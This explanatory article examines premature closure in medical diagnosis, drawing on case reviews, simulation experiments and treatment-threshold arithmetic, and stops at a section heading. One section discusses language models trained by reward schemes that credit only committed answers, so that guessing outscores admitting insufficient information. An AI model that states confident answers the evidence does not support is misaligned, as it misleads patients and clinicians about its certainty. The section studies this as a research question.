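# Premature Closure in Medical Diagnosis and AI Systems Trained to Give One Answer

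## What is premature closure, and what would it be in an AI system?

Premature closure is an error in medical reasoning in which a doctor accepts a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives before the evidence warrants it. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) gave the standard wording in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*: "the failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached". In 2026 AI researchers applied the term to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can also give a definite answer when the information they are given does not support one. It is an open question whether the two failures have much in common beyond the name, and whether the way developers train these models causes the failure in AI.

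### A brain tumour treated as vasculitis

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) comments on the case of a previously healthy 44-year-old man who went to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. His neurological examination was normal, but scans showed masses in two regions of the brain, which suggested cancer or infection. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting three groups of specialists, the doctors made a provisional diagnosis of vasculitis of the central nervous system. They started him on steroids and cyclophosphamide, a drug that suppresses the immune system. His symptoms improved and he went home.

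Over the next month he continued to feel well, but repeat MRI scans showed the lesions getting worse. His doctors slowly reduced the steroids because he felt better, and another scan showed further progression. Four months after his first visit he came back disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma multiforme, an aggressive brain cancer, and he declined rapidly after surgery and chemotherapy. A later review of the records found that during the outpatient visits his doctors had stopped calling the vasculitis diagnosis "provisional" and had come to treat it as certain, both in their notes and in their thinking, although the scans suggested otherwise.

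An earlier diagnosis would probably not have saved him, since more than 95% of patients with this cancer die within three years. But as Newman-Toker points out, a man who knew he was dying might have chosen to spend the year differently.

### How doctors reach a diagnosis

*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle. A patient brings a complaint, and the doctor asks questions, examines the patient and forms initial hypotheses. The list of conditions that could explain the findings is called the differential diagnosis, and each new result lengthens, shortens or reorders it. For a new headache at 44, the most likely causes are migraine and tension headache. The patient's trouble finding words added stroke, tumour and seizure to the list, the scans moved cancer and infection to the top, and the biopsy added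 vasculitis.

A working diagnosis is the one a doctor acts on for now while staying open to revising it (the National Academies use the term more loosely, so that it can cover a whole list of candidates). Before making it the final diagnosis, the doctor should verify it by asking whether it accounts for all the signs and symptoms, whether it fits this patient, and whether a single disease is enough to explain everything. The doctor doesn't need to be certain before starting treatment, but should reduce uncertainty enough to make a good decision about what to do next. The patient's response to treatment then provides more evidence about the diagnosis.

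By this standard the choice of vasculitis was sound. It explained all the recent symptoms, and waiting was risky because untreated vasculitis can lead to a stroke. Newman-Toker calls both the working diagnosis and the early treatment reasonable. The trouble began with how the team interpreted the improvement on steroids. Steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours, so the improvement did little to distinguish vasculitis from a tumour, though doctors naturally treat a response to treatment as another test of the diagnosis.

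Some invented figures show how little it was worth. Suppose that vasculitis and tumour are the only candidates, that the odds after the biopsy are 3 to 1 for vasculitis (a probability of 75%), and that 80% of vasculitis patients improve on steroids against 70% of tumour patients. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two rates:

3 × (0.80 / 0.70) ≈ 3.4

The probability of vasculitis rises from 75% to about 77%. If lesions are five times as likely to keep progressing under treatment with a tumour as with vasculitis, seeing them do so lowers the odds of vasculitis to about 0.7 to 1, or 41%, and the tumour is the leading candidate again. A doctor who was still considering both diseases would have had grounds for a second biopsy well before the fourth month.

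*The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a 2025 primer from the CODEX centre at the University of California, San Francisco, describes premature closure as clinicians treating a working diagnosis as final and pursuing no further work-up.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and stopping the search

Medical writers often don't distinguish premature closure from related terms. The UCSF CODEX table of biases, for example, puts anchoring and premature closure in a single row. The terms are worth separating because they refer to different moments at which a diagnosis can go wrong.

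Anchoring is giving too much weight to an early piece of information or a first impression. Here the anchor would be the first biopsy report, if doctors gave it so much weight that later scans barely changed their opinion. Confirmation bias is seeking or favouring evidence that supports a hypothesis one already holds, as when a doctor counts the relief from steroids as evidence for vasculitis and explains away the scans. The Betsy Lehman Center (2023), a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, defines search satisficing as calling off a search once something has been found. Radiologists call it satisfaction of search, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (2016) describes as the tendency to stop looking for further abnormalities on a scan after finding one that suggests a probable diagnosis. The closest parallel in this case is the four months between the first tissue sample and the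 second. Premature closure is the step at which doctors dropped the tumour from the list of possible diagnoses.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, separate the two biases by when they occur. Anchoring affects how a doctor weighs information at the outset, and the anchor can be irrelevant. In other settings, even random numbers shift people's estimates. Confirmation bias begins once the doctor has a hypothesis, and it distorts how they search for and interpret evidence from then on. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because in both cases the doctor keeps the first diagnosis despite contrary findings. Martínez and Martínez were responding to an experiment in which the patient suggested a diagnosis to the doctor. Because such a suggestion is both an early cue and a hypothesis, the experiment could not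 show which bias was at work.

They propose an experiment that could distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. Some doctors would get a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a cue that suggests a disease. Half of each group would write down their own hypotheses before the cue and half afterwards. The researchers would also record which tests each doctor orders, because a doctor who orders only tests that could support the suggested disease is showing confirmation bias rather than simple anchoring. The summary of the glioblastoma case doesn't include this kind of information, so it would be rash to say how much each bias contributed.

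The errors can also reinforce one another. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017) describes recovery from an anchor as adjustment, in which the doctor looks for data for and against the first idea. Premature closure ends that search too early, and confirmation bias skews it toward data that support the first idea.

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, regard premature closure as a consequence of doctors' confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis, rather than as a bias. They blame the misleading information that prompted the hypothesis. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, agrees that the term is a convenient label for how someone reaches a wrong diagnosis, but warns that a finding that points towards another disease should raise the probability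 of that disease. A doctor who moves towards that diagnosis is responding rationally, even if the finding turns out to be misleading. A wrong diagnosis therefore does not prove premature closure. One must also show that the doctor dropped an alternative that the evidence still supported.

### Fast and slow thinking

Most accounts of these errors draw on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Fast thinking (System 1, or Type 1) is automatic and works by recognising patterns, as when a doctor sees a bull's-eye rash and knows it for Lyme disease. Slow thinking (System 2, or Type 2) is deliberate and demands more of memory. Doctors use it to work out what should follow if a hypothesis is true, for example that a patient with diabetes should have a blood sugar above 126 mg/dl after an eight-hour fast. Experienced doctors rely more on fast thinking because they have stored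 more patterns. Fast thinking uses heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and the National Academies use the term "cognitive bias" for a heuristic that fails.

The theory of fast and slow thinking does not support describing premature closure simply as a fast guess that slow thinking never checked. Psychologists disagree about whether the two kinds of thinking run side by side or slow thinking only occasionally overrides fast thinking. Slow thinking also goes wrong, most obviously when the doctor lacks the relevant knowledge, and Martínez and Martínez note that people under-correct for an anchor even when they deliberate. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that the theory has limited power to explain diagnostic mistakes. The vasculitis diagnosis rested on a biopsy and the advice of three specialties, so it was hardly a snap judgement.

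### Language models and the reward for a final answer

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train a network of adjustable values, often billions of them, to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of writing. The trained model answers a question by writing its reply one piece at a time. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make highly rewarded replies more likely.

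In one common version the reward comes from a second model that has learned which replies people prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a version in which a fixed checking function takes that second model's place. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the usual form. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program extracts the answer and compares it with the key. The reward R is 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Training then maximises the average reward over all the questions:

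J = E[ R(o, y) ]

where o is the model's output and y is the answer in the key. The method suits mathematics and computer programming, where a program can check the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cautions that it works only where such checks exist and that even there the reward captures a narrow notion of quality. A key for a medical case, for instance, would record what the patient turned out to have. It would not record whether the findings were enough to say so.

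Answer-forcing is training or scoring that gives credit only for a committed answer. If a model has probability p of matching the answer key, a guess scores p on average. A reply that the information is insufficient doesn't match the key and scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right does better on average. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not have to work this way. Developers can include questions whose correct answer is "cannot be determined", and the same automatic check will then reward the model for holding back. Experiments are needed to establish how far this arithmetic applies to the behaviour of trained models.

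The alternative to a committed answer is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, for instance by saying that the information is insufficient. Definitions vary. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, defines abstention as refusal to answer. It counts a reply as partial abstention if the model says it doesn't know and then guesses, and it excludes replies that only reframe the question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a set of test questions, also counts replies that express high uncertainty or point out a flaw in the question. The medical counterpart is the chart entry "not yet diagnosed", which some doctors recommend for patients whose condition is still unclear at the end of a visit.

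### Three behaviours under one name

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, define premature closure in a language model as "inappropriate commitment under uncertainty". Their broad definition covers any answer or advice given when it would be safer to ask for more information, abstain, send the patient to urgent care or refuse. One of their tests is an exam question with the correct option removed. Another is a request to write discharge notes for a child with clear signs of appendicitis, where the danger is following a bad instruction. A comparison with doctors needs to separate at least three behaviours.

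A model may answer when no correct answer is possible. The clearest example is an exam question with no correct option, where further thought or information cannot produce a right choice and the model should respond that none is correct. Doctors seldom face this situation, because a patient with symptoms has some condition and the doctor can usually order another test or wait a week.

A model may also stop looking too soon, when an answer exists and more information would reveal it. Tests that hand over the complete case cannot detect this, and Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, object that most tests do exactly that. In their own test, on blood cancers, the model starts from a short description and has to request each further item. This separates knowing what to ask for from knowing how to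 interpret it. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, use a simpler arrangement in which findings arrive one at a time, whether or not the model asks, and at each turn it must either wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. They mark the first turn at which the findings rule out all but the correct one:

t* = min { t : C(t) = {y*} }

Here C(t) is the set of diagnoses still compatible with the findings at turn t, and y* is the correct diagnosis. Any answer before t* is premature, even a correct one, which Feng and colleagues treat as a lucky guess. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a similar test with psychiatric cases, sets the threshold at the point where experts judged the information sufficient.

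A boundary like t* is far more exact than anything in a hospital chart, but it is also stricter than good medical practice. A tumour was still possible when the doctors first treated the man for vasculitis, so their reasonable working diagnosis would count as premature under this rule. The rule also makes every answer final, whereas doctors can act on a diagnosis and change it later.

Overconfidence, finally, is confidence that exceeds the actual rate of being right. Calibration is the match between the two: of all the diagnoses a well-calibrated doctor holds with 80% confidence, about 80% prove correct. Newman-Toker suggests that doctors attach a percentage to each diagnosis and compare their figures with what happens to their patients. For models, Feng and colleagues use a standard measure, the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap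 in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × | acc_m − conf_m |

where group m holds n_m answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points. Confidence and timing can come apart. A model that commits after two findings, reports 40% confidence and proves right 40% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has still answered too early. Another may read the entire file and be far too sure of its conclusion.

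In the glioblastoma case, the team stopped searching for other diagnoses and grew more confident without evidence to support it. The question was answerable, and a second biopsy eventually settled it. Evidence that models pick an option from a list with no correct answer therefore bears only indirectly on whether they would have made this team's mistake.

The causes may differ too. Psychologists describe a need for cognitive closure, the desire for any firm answer over continued uncertainty. A model can guess without this desire if its training rewarded guessing. This difference matters for remedies doctors have devised, such as the differential-diagnosis checklist and the diagnostic time-out. The checklist lists possible causes of a symptom for the doctor to read before settling on a diagnosis, and the time-out is a planned pause to reconsider the working diagnosis. Both prompt a person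 to think again, but neither changes what a training procedure rewards.

So the comparison is a hypothesis, and it may be only partly right. Models may show only one of the three behaviours. If they do commit too early, answer-forcing may or may not be the reason. Comparing the same model before and after such training is one way to test this. If it guesses just as readily before the training, the reward didn't cause the guessing.

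## How often does settling too early cause a wrong diagnosis?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often settling too early causes a wrong diagnosis in ordinary medical practice. Doctors who review known errors often name premature closure among the main causes, but they judge each case knowing how it ended. Experiments avoid that problem and show that an early wrong idea can mislead doctors badly, but they don't measure how often such ideas arise in a real clinic. Researchers also still argue over whether the doctors in these experiments went wrong by stopping too soon.

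### One hundred diagnostic errors

Much of the concern goes back to *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, the 2005 review that supplied the standard definition. Graber, Franklin and Gordon gathered 100 errors involving internists (specialists in adult medicine) from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that had contributed to each error.

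They attributed seven cases entirely to "no fault" errors. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. System-related factors, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, contributed to 65% of cases, and cognitive factors to 74%. Since only 93 cases had either kind, about 46 must have had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2021) put its share in this review at about 3% in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*.

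Ranking premature closure as the most common single cause is a weaker finding than it may sound, because there were nearly six factors per case and removing one might not have prevented the error. The ranking also depends on who reviews the cases. In *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*, Croskerry and Campbell (2021) reviewed 30 emergency-department cases and found 168 instances of bias. Anchoring was the most common, appearing in 16 cases, while premature closure appeared in 10, as did confirmation bias and two others. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of earlier research, describes a study of patients who went to an ordinary ward and then needed intensive care within 48 hours. Where the diagnoses did not match, anchoring was the most prominent bias in the 2019 cases.

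All these reviewers began with patients whose care had gone wrong, so their samples excluded doctors who stopped early and were right. Suppose doctors make 1,000 diagnoses. They stop early in 400 and get 20 wrong, and they keep looking in the other 600 and get 30 wrong. Reviewers who studied the 50 errors would find early stopping in 40% of them, and might well list it as the most common factor. But the error rate is 5% either way, so stopping early caused no extra errors. To show that premature closure causes errors, researchers have to compare doctors who close early with similar doctors who don't.

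### Judging a case when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. Anyone who knows that the man with suspected vasculitis turned out to have a brain tumour will see his worsening scans as a plain warning, but his doctors had to interpret them without knowing this. In the commentary on that case for AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Newman-Toker gives three reasons why reviews of diagnosis are so open to this bias. Errors often come to light long after they happen, doctors write down little of their reasoning, and experts disagree about what the correct process would have been.

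In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) measured how much a case's outcome affects the number of biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out, from a list, the biases in each doctor's reasoning. Half the cases had endings that implied the diagnosis was right, and half had endings that implied it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed right and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong.

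These readers were not new to the subject. Zwaan and colleagues had recruited them from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine. Even so, they could not agree on which biases a case contained. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of judgements on which readers agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two readers each tick "premature closure" at random for half the cases, they will agree 50% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 52% of the time, kappa is (0.52 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.04. Perfect agreement would give 1. The values in this study ran from 0.000 to 0.044, so one reader's opinion that a doctor had closed too early gave almost no indication of whether another reader would agree.

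Graber and his colleagues had records and interviews to work from, whereas the 37 physicians had short cases chosen for their ambiguity, so it would be going too far to conclude that Graber's team was guessing. Reviewers may also find it easier to tell a communication failure from a thinking error than to tell one thinking error from another. The part of the 2005 review most open to doubt is its ranking of individual causes, which put premature closure first.

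In an older study, *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) gave three case summaries to physicians, residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) and medical students, and asked them to draw up complete, precise lists of the patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent, and this time the raters agreed well on where it occurred, probably because they could check whether a list was complete. Raters who have to spot a bias in someone's reasoning must guess what that person was thinking. However, an incomplete list is only an indirect sign of premature closure, because a student may leave a problem off either because they stopped thinking or because they never knew it mattered.

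### A wrong diagnosis planted in advance

Experiments avoid hindsight bias because the researchers decide beforehand what is wrong with the patient and what misleading information the doctor will receive. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues did this in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), using a mannequin that had a pulse, breathed and answered questions through a loudspeaker. It simulated a 49-year-old man having a heart attack. He told each participant that his family doctor had sent him to hospital after he phoned about chest pain and breathlessness.

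Three versions of the case differed only in whether the patient said his family doctor suspected a heart attack, suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), or had just called it an emergency. The researchers randomly assigned 156 fourth-year medical students to the three versions. When the family doctor had named no disease, 48 of 52 students (92%) recognised the heart attack. When he had suggested a heart attack, 49 of 52 did (94%). When he had suggested an embolism, only 14 of 52 did (27%), and 31 students gave embolism as their own diagnosis.

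Meyer and colleagues then gave 44 physicians either the neutral or the misleading version. With no suggested diagnosis, 20 of 21 were right (95%). After the wrong suggestion, 15 of 23 were right (65%), and six of the eight who were wrong diagnosed embolism. The wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points among physicians and about 65 among students.

In the recordings, students who heard the wrong diagnosis asked a median of seven questions, the same as the neutral group, even though they had five minutes instead of four. They did little to test the suggestion. The median student asked only one question aimed at embolism, although the mannequin was scripted to report no cough, swollen leg, pain on breathing or recent travel, answers that would have counted against it. Their actions also followed the suggested diagnosis. Twenty-two of the 52 ordered a blood test used to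 look for clots, which nobody in the neutral group did, and only one gave aspirin, compared with nine in the neutral group.

The result is more relevant to premature closure because Meyer and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the participant mentioned a heart attack even as one possibility. So nearly three-quarters of the misled students did not mention a heart attack at all, although the patient had crushing chest pain spreading to his neck and left arm. But the senior doctor in the scenario asked only for a presumptive diagnosis, so some students may have considered a heart attack without saying so. Meyer and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of premature closure, confirmation bias, anchoring and framing, which is the effect of how someone presents a problem.

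How much a wrong diagnosis harms the patient depends on what happens next. An electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the mistake. Among physicians given the wrong diagnosis, 21 of 23 either recognised the heart attack or ordered this test, compared with 28 of 52 students. Most of the physicians who named the wrong disease had therefore ordered a test that could correct their error.

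### Heart failure on the triage note

Studies using a mannequin can't measure how often this happens to real patients. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for the effect in records of 108,019 emergency visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and had come in short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism.

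Before the doctor arrives, a nurse writes down the reason for the visit. The note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of these visits and gave a more general reason, such as "shortness of breath", in the rest. Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and risk factors for clots. Doctors tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% when it didn't. When they did test, they took 15.5 minutes longer to do so if the note mentioned heart failure. They also ordered blood tests for heart failure more often when the note mentioned it, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%.

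Doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department in 0.08% of visits where the note mentioned heart failure and 0.23% of visits where it didn't. Within 30 days, the rates were nearly the same, at 1.2% and 1.1%. Ly and colleagues conclude that mentioning heart failure in the note was associated with late diagnosis. They assume that most of the clots found within 30 days were already there at the first visit.

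The nurse's note may have been a reasonable sign that an embolism was unlikely, since patients whose note mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for clots. If they had also had fewer embolisms, testing them less would have been good medicine. The 30-day figures show no sign of that, though the margin of error allows for a rate up to 0.23 percentage points lower, or about a fifth, compared with a drop of about a third in testing. Doctors may also have anchored on the patient's words rather than the note, because patients who told the nurse that their heart failure was acting up probably told the doctor the same thing. The records can't rule this out.

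The effect on missed clots was small in absolute terms. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, so a difference of 0.15 percentage points amounts to six or seven more late diagnoses over eight years across 104 hospitals and clinics. On the same assumption about the 30-day figures, emergency doctors missed roughly four in five embolisms even when the nurse had written nothing about heart failure. Ly and colleagues say anchoring probably contributes little to delayed diagnosis compared with other causes.

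The study also does not show premature closure. A doctor who orders no test may have forgotten about embolism, or may have considered it and judged it too unlikely to pursue. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to two critics, Ly and Song accepted that earlier research on anchoring had used numbers as anchors, and that controlled experiments on anchoring to a diagnosis would be useful. They maintained that their study was among the first evidence of anchoring to a diagnosis in a clinical setting.

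### A distracting finding and the time spent reading

Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues set out to observe premature closure directly. They reasoned that a doctor who has already accepted a diagnosis will pay less attention to further information and so read it faster, while a doctor torn between two diagnoses should slow down. Reading time could therefore be used to tell whether a doctor had already settled on a diagnosis.

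Al Essa and colleagues recruited 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun their clinical training. Each student diagnosed 12 different written cases based on real patients. For each student, four cases began with a "salient distracting finding", a striking detail that suggests the wrong disease, four ended with one, and four had none. In one example, a 45-year-old man has pain in his upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular and he has spider-like blood vessels on his chest, all of which fit cirrhosis. The distracting finding is an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, which might lead a student to conclude that the cancer has come back.

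The computer showed the history, physical examination and laboratory results on separate screens and recorded the time spent on each. Two experts scored each diagnosis 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. The average scores were as follows.

| | No distracting finding | At the end | At the beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Errors that matched the distracting finding | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
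| Reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.463 | 0.436 |
| Reading time on the examination screen | 0.486 | 0.466 | 0.410 |

Students did worse with the distracting finding in either place, but they read significantly faster only when it came at the beginning. The difference was about a twentieth of a second per word, or eight seconds out of 73 over a 150-word case.

Overall reading time is imperfect evidence because it includes the distracting sentences, which would lower the average wherever they appeared if they happened to be easy to read. The examination screen allows a cleaner comparison because it comes between the beginning and the end, where those sentences appear. Students who had already seen the distracting finding read this screen at 0.410 seconds per word. Students who would see it later took 0.466 seconds, close to the 0.486 of students who would never see it, as expected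 when neither group had seen it yet. So the students do seem to have hurried through the examination once they had a wrong idea in mind.

The students were told to imagine a busy emergency room with little time left, to work as quickly as possible, and that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have enlarged the effect, and that faster reading doesn't prove premature closure, because students might have been skimming for details that confirmed their first idea. The students' low scores are another reason for caution. They scored 0.27 even without any distraction, so they were failing most of the cases anyway, and experienced doctors might read quite differently.

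### Would a perfect calculator make the same mistake?

In his August 2026 commentary on the experiment, Norman argues that the students may have been responding rationally. Only the experimenters knew that the finding was a distraction, and a history of prostate cancer does make recurrent cancer more likely. He reports that he used AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case and got the result he expected.

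Each finding multiplies the odds, as in the steroid example, so the final odds are the same whatever order the findings arrive in. Anyone who calculated the odds perfectly would therefore be wrong just as often whether the distracting finding came first or last.

That is close to what happened. Accuracy was 0.17 with a late distracting finding and 0.11 with an early one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates of errors that matched the distracting finding were even closer, at 0.30 when it came late and 0.33 when it came early. The rate was 0.13 without the finding, so a late one added about 0.17 and an early one about 0.20. Most of the increase therefore occurred even when students had read nearly everything else in the case first. Rushing through the rest of the case can't explain those errors, although some students may have settled on the last thing they read without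 going back over the earlier findings.

The reading times are harder for Norman to explain. Under Bayes' rule, nothing in the history is a reason to read the examination faster, and he concedes that his calculation would not reproduce the difference between early and late. He could reply that a sensible doctor spends less effort on new information once one diagnosis is much more likely than the others, but the students scored so poorly even on the straightforward cases that they had little reason to be confident.

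Norman's argument also has a gap, because a finding can raise the probability of the wrong disease without making it the most probable one. The lawyer still has an irregular liver, spider-like vessels and a long history of drinking, so someone who calculates the probabilities well might raise their estimate for cancer and still answer cirrhosis. Whether they should depends on how strongly each finding favours one disease over the other, which preclinical students may not know.

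The same objection applies to the mannequin experiment. A family doctor's opinion is evidence, and participants were right to take embolism more seriously after hearing it. It is less clear why they then asked so few questions that could have shown it was wrong. Together, the experiments suggest that misleading information does much of its harm by being persuasive and that stopping early adds to that harm, though nobody has measured well by how much.

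### A cause of error or a name for it?

Al Essa and colleagues treat premature closure as a step between misleading information and a wrong diagnosis, while Norman treats it as a label for how someone reached a wrong diagnosis. If it is a step, stopping early helps cause the error, even though something else triggered it, and getting the doctor to keep looking should prevent some mistakes. If it is only a label, making the doctor continue may achieve nothing, because a longer look at the same findings would lead to the same conclusion. Researchers could test which view is right by giving every participant the same misleading finding and making only some of them keep considering alternatives. Al Essa and colleagues didn't do this, but trials of checklists and enforced pauses come closer.

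Croskerry, an emergency physician at Dalhousie University in Canada, is the leading advocate of the view that biases cause many diagnostic errors, but his own data also place premature closure late in the sequence. He and Campbell recorded the order in which biases arose in their 30 cases. Anchoring had an average position of 1.69 and premature closure 3.89, after framing and the nurse's initial triage had already had an effect. They reconstructed this order afterward, so it is subject to all the problems that Zwaan and colleagues found. Still, it suggests that the two camps agree more about when premature closure occurs than about what starts the process.

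### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) regard heuristics and biases as fundamental to understanding diagnosis and think clinicians have been too slow to take an interest in cognitive science. The 2005 review by Graber and colleagues supports them, since it found much more faulty reasoning than faulty knowledge. In one example, a doctor diagnosed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the patient had a high white blood cell count, but the count was stable and was due to a bone marrow disorder. The reviewers classed this as giving too much weight to a finding.

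Norman, Schmidt and Mamede interpret such cases differently, arguing that a doctor who knew exactly how white cell counts behave in that disorder might never have made the mistake. They think the important thing is knowing which findings distinguish similar diseases. Schmidt and Mamede, who both worked on the reading-time experiment, say with their colleagues that doctors who have this knowledge resist misleading cues. They cite several experiments. In one of them, *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) first assessed what 68 Dutch residents knew and then looked at which of them were misled by an early distraction.

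*Diagnostic errors by medical students* (Braun, Zwaan and colleagues, 2017) shows how a reviewer could mistake missing knowledge for premature closure. In the study, 88 students in Munich each worked through eight computer-based cases of breathlessness. The program logged every screen they opened, and after each case they explained their diagnosis in writing. The students got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. Braun and colleagues attributed 24% of the errors to poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16% to inadequate knowledge, and 10% to premature closure, even though that last category also included confirmation bias and failed heuristics.

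One student found the bacteria that indicate tuberculosis in a patient's test results, couldn't remember what they meant, and diagnosed "infection". On a hospital chart, this would look as if a doctor had settled for a vague answer and never considered tuberculosis. Only the student's explanation shows that the student lacked the knowledge. The 2005 review had less detail about what each doctor was thinking, so Braun and colleagues suspect it may have classified some gaps in knowledge as premature closure.

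In the mannequin experiment, by contrast, lack of knowledge can't explain why the students who heard the wrong diagnosis did so much worse. Students were randomly assigned to hear it, and the groups did equally well on a knowledge test. Among the misled students, those who still reached the right diagnosis knew no more than those who didn't. Students who asked what the pain felt like and where it spread were more likely to get the right answer, but those who had listed these features on the test as typical signs of a heart attack were no more likely to ask about them.

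The test asked for the typical symptoms of a heart attack, not how to tell a heart attack from an embolism, which is the knowledge Mamede and her colleagues consider protective, so this result doesn't refute them. The physicians, who had presumably seen both conditions, were misled less than half as much as the students. In *'This time is different'*, a commentary on the experiment with Dutch residents, Dhaliwal (2024) likewise says that the usual difficulty in practice is distinguishing common conditions such as pneumonia and heart failure, rather than recognising rare ones. His earlier commentary, *Premature closure? Not so fast* (2017), appeared in the same journal issue as the study by Zwaan and colleagues. Al Essa and colleagues cite that commentary to support the point that slow thinking goes wrong as well as fast thinking.

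If missing knowledge is the main cause of premature closure, more experienced doctors should do it less often. Voytovich and colleagues found it equally common at every level of training, which counts against that explanation, though they used only three cases. Braun and colleagues say it increases with expertise, but they compared its share of errors rather than how often it occurs. Suppose a student makes 100 errors, 10 of them through premature closure, and years of practice remove 70 of the others. Premature closure now accounts for a third of the doctor's errors instead of a tenth, though it happens no more often than before.

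## When is it right to stop looking, and can doctors tell?

A doctor is right to stop looking when nothing further they could reasonably find out would change what they do for the patient. By this standard, whether a doctor stopped too early doesn't depend on how the case turned out. But to apply it, a doctor needs a fair idea of how likely each disease is, and doctors' estimates are often poor. Doctors tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, but the difference is too small for them to safely stop just because they feel sure.

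### The treatment threshold

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor must either admit him or send him home. Count the harm of missing a heart attack as 100 and the harm of a needless admission as 5. These figures are invented, and only the ratio between them matters. If the probability of a heart attack is p, the expected loss is 100p for sending the patient home and 5(1 − p) for admitting him. The two are equal when

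100p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 5 / 105 ≈ 4.8%

The doctor should admit the patient if the probability of disease is above 4.8%, the treatment threshold, and send him home if it is below. More generally, if B is what a patient with the disease gains from treatment and H is what a patient without it loses, the threshold is H / (B + H). The threshold is therefore low for a safe treatment of a deadly disease and high for a toxic treatment of a mild one.

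According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a doctor reaches "diagnostic closure" at this threshold, when the disease is probable enough to begin managing it. The agency says the threshold varies with the disease, the treatment and how much risk the doctor and patient will tolerate. If a needless admission counts as 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 9.1%. Two careful doctors can therefore stop at different points if they weigh the harms differently.

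The threshold also explains why a doctor can be right to act on a diagnosis that is probably wrong. When the probability of a heart attack is 10%, admitting the patient is better than sending him home, even though nine out of ten such patients are not having one. Physicians seem to recognise this. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low*, a study based on interviews with 20 physicians from 16 hospitals, separates confidence in a diagnosis from confidence in what to do next.

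### When another test is worth having

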